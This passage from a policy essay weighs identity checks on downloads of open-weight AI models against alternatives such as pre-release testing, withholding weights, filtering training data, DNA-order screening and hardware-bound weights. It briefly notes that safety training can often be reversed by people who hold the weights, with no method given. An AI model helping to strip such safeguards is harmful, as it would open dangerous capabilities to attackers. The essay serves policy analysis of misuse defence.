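On this evidence, an identity check would probably stop some careless or impulsive people and slow a few others. It would be much less useful for identifying an attacker afterwards, because a download record doesn't connect anyone to a particular attack.

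### Once copies exist

An attacker whom one site turns away may find the same model, or one just as good, somewhere else. Suppose a check turns away a share *d* of attackers, and a share *a* of those people get an equivalent model from another source. The check then reduces the number of attackers with such a model by

*d* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose an identity check turns away half of all attackers, but 95 percent of those find another source. The check then reduces the number of attackers who get the model by 2.5 percent. A stricter check that turns away 90 percent would raise the reduction to only 4.5 percent. If only 20 percent of those turned away could find another source, the original check would achieve a reduction of 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the availability of other copies matters more than the quality of the check.

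For models that are already public, *a* is probably close to 1. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 permits people to modify and distribute the model. They can therefore lawfully supply copies without checking anyone's identity. If the developer of such a model started requiring identity checks now, people could still get copies from many other sources.

A rule for future models would avoid that problem only if it covered every developer able to make an equivalent. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable open-weight systems. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of adopting identity checks, the chance that all seven would do so would be about 48 percent. But their decisions would not be independent, because Beijing could order all of them to comply or choose not to, regardless of American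 law.

Slater argues more generally that such rules fit badly because many safety proposals assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens to it afterwards, whereas open development often has no such company.

Supporters can reply that an imperfect check may be enough if it causes a delay, because that gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Z.ai created a shorter window by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. According to Axios, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after that.

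But Z.ai's window depended on keeping the weights private. An identity check at publication would not have extended it by much, since a single recipient could repost the file the same day. Computing costs also deter some people who have the file, but not for long. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

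Identity checks could even make matters worse. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that if a government restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will move to informal channels, foreign suppliers and private machines. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the models would be almost as easy to get. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned about poorer countries, which mostly can't train large models and would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

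His evidence comes from related subjects. In 2025, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that year, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organizations had prohibited. Both are evidence that people evade restrictions on things they want, but neither measures how many would do so to avoid showing a passport. If an identity check took two minutes and accepted documents from most countries, many people would probably complete it, but those who went elsewhere would include the people it was meant to screen out.

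### Less intrusive measures

Even if identity checks stopped some misuse, other measures might stop as much of it without collecting names.

| Measure | What it asks of ordinary users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Nothing | A test can miss dangers, and someone must act on the result |
| Withholding the most dangerous weights | To use a hosted or weaker model | Another developer may publish an equivalent |
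| Safeguards built into the weights | Nothing | Attackers can remove most of them |
| Screening DNA orders | Nothing, unless they order DNA | Does nothing about cyberattacks |
| Faster security updates | To install them | Many machines run old software for years |

Testing has the broadest support of any measure. Amodei thinks it is close to a consensus, and the signatories of the July letter favor rigorous evaluation. But its limits are well known. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." In February 2026, despite extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

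A test also accomplishes little unless someone can act on the result. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They had no power over Moonshot, a Chinese company, and it went ahead with the release. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and would need the Chinese government's cooperation. Identity checks have the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer them to testing.

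If a test shows that a model is dangerous, its developer can withhold the weights and offer a hosted version instead. For that model, withholding the weights works far better than checking the identity of people who download them, because the developer can still monitor users and cut them off. It is also less intrusive for users of other models, but more restrictive for anyone who needs this model's weights. A government would need a licensing system, or something like it, to enforce such decisions. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any such system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

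Developers can also try to make the published weights safer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little, because people with the weights can often reverse it easily, according to AISI. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material, far more than models with ordinary safeguards can withstand, and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. It could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

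Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous without much harm to a model's ability to write software or summarize reports. But a model can hardly learn to repair security flaws if its training data leaves out what they are.

Biology also has a physical step that governments can control. The genome of the 1918 influenza virus has been public since 2005, and anyone can download it without identification. Governments have concentrated on the companies that turn such sequences into DNA. Applied to AI, this approach would mean leaving model weights alone and checking the people who order dangerous material. The experiment with 38 companies showed that DNA screening needs improvement. But better screening would protect against misuse of any model, including copies already on people's laptops and models from countries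 with no identity rule, and it would also catch people who had never used AI.

Hacking has no such physical step, but finding and patching software flaws faster can defend against it without requiring downloaders to identify themselves. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. If that delay shrinks from weeks to hours, an attacker has much less time to use the exploit. Z.ai has also offered to have one of its models scan open-source projects for flaws. These measures won't protect an old hospital computer that nobody updates, but an identity check would protect it only if the attacker couldn't get a model anywhere.

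Gomes would put the controls in hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and block large jobs that lack approval. This could reach people who already have the weights. But replacing existing chips would take years, and monitoring computing is arguably more intrusive than a one-time passport check, so this isn't a good example of a gentler alternative.

Together, testing, selective withholding, filtered training data and DNA screening seem likely to prevent more harm than identity checks on public downloads, and they place almost no burden on ordinary users. A government could adopt identity checks as well, as their supporters could argue, but this is reasonable only if the checks prevent enough additional harm to justify the burden they impose.

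### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost

The possible harm is large enough to justify considerable expense. US officials put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion. Checking all 13 million Hugging Face users would cost about $19.5 million at the list price given earlier. The checks would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of one such attack in the following year by 0.2 percentage points.

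Whether they could do that depends on how many attackers find another source. If the checks prevent 2.5 percent of attacks, as in the first example above, the chance of a $10 billion attack using a downloaded model would have to be about 8 percent a year for the checks to break even. If they prevent 40 percent, it would have to be only about 0.5 percent. For a pandemic that killed millions, the break-even chance would be far lower in both cases.

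On those figures alone, a supporter might therefore be right to argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of a pandemic is worth $19.5 million. But that figure doesn't account for stolen documents, developers who can't pass a check or volunteers who stop publishing. The supporter would also be assuming that checks can only reduce risk. Checks could increase it if they drive people to unscreened foreign sites, as Gomes fears, or leave a small firm waiting for approval during a break-in. Because the expected benefit is so small, it is uncertain whether checks would reduce risk overall.

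### When the recipients are few

If a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, the argument fails mainly at its third premise, because attackers can get the same or a similar model without an identity check. That also undermines the fifth premise, since the checks lose most of their benefit but keep their burdens. The fourth premise is doubtful at best. The first holds for a few models and the second for some attackers, but that isn't enough to support the conclusion.

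The argument is much stronger if a laboratory withholds a dangerous model from the public and gives the weights to, say, 50 organizations. Some of them would have good reasons to request the weights because, as AISI points out, some safety research requires them.

With so few applicants, the laboratory can do much more than check passports. It can telephone a university, visit a company's office, ask who will have access and test the security of the computers that will hold the files. Famous Chollima's invented companies might pass a quick check of their websites but would have more trouble with a visit. At an assumed $20,000 per organization, thorough vetting would cost $1 million in total, which a laboratory that trains frontier models can afford. The vetting would not affect anyone who downloads ordinary open models.

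The checks would also still matter after the weights had been handed over, because a rejected applicant would have no public copy to use instead. This holds only as long as nobody leaks the file. If each of 50 recipients had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 percent.

Technology may eventually reduce that risk. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard proposed by the security company OPAQUE. In schemes of this kind, the developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a machine that can prove it is on the approved list, so a stolen file is useless elsewhere. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of proofs from real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the lock would stop a determined thief. Developers couldn't use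 such a lock for a public release, which is meant to let people run the model on any machine they like.

A laboratory that vets a small group could favor its business partners, or shut out critics and researchers from countries it considers awkward. An independent body, such as the one Toh and Jain want to assign models to tiers, could set the criteria and hear appeals. It should also decide when the vetting ends. If another developer publishes an equally capable model, rejected applicants can download that one instead, and the laboratory has little reason to keep checking. Recent trends in hacking ability suggest that such a model would appear in about half a year.
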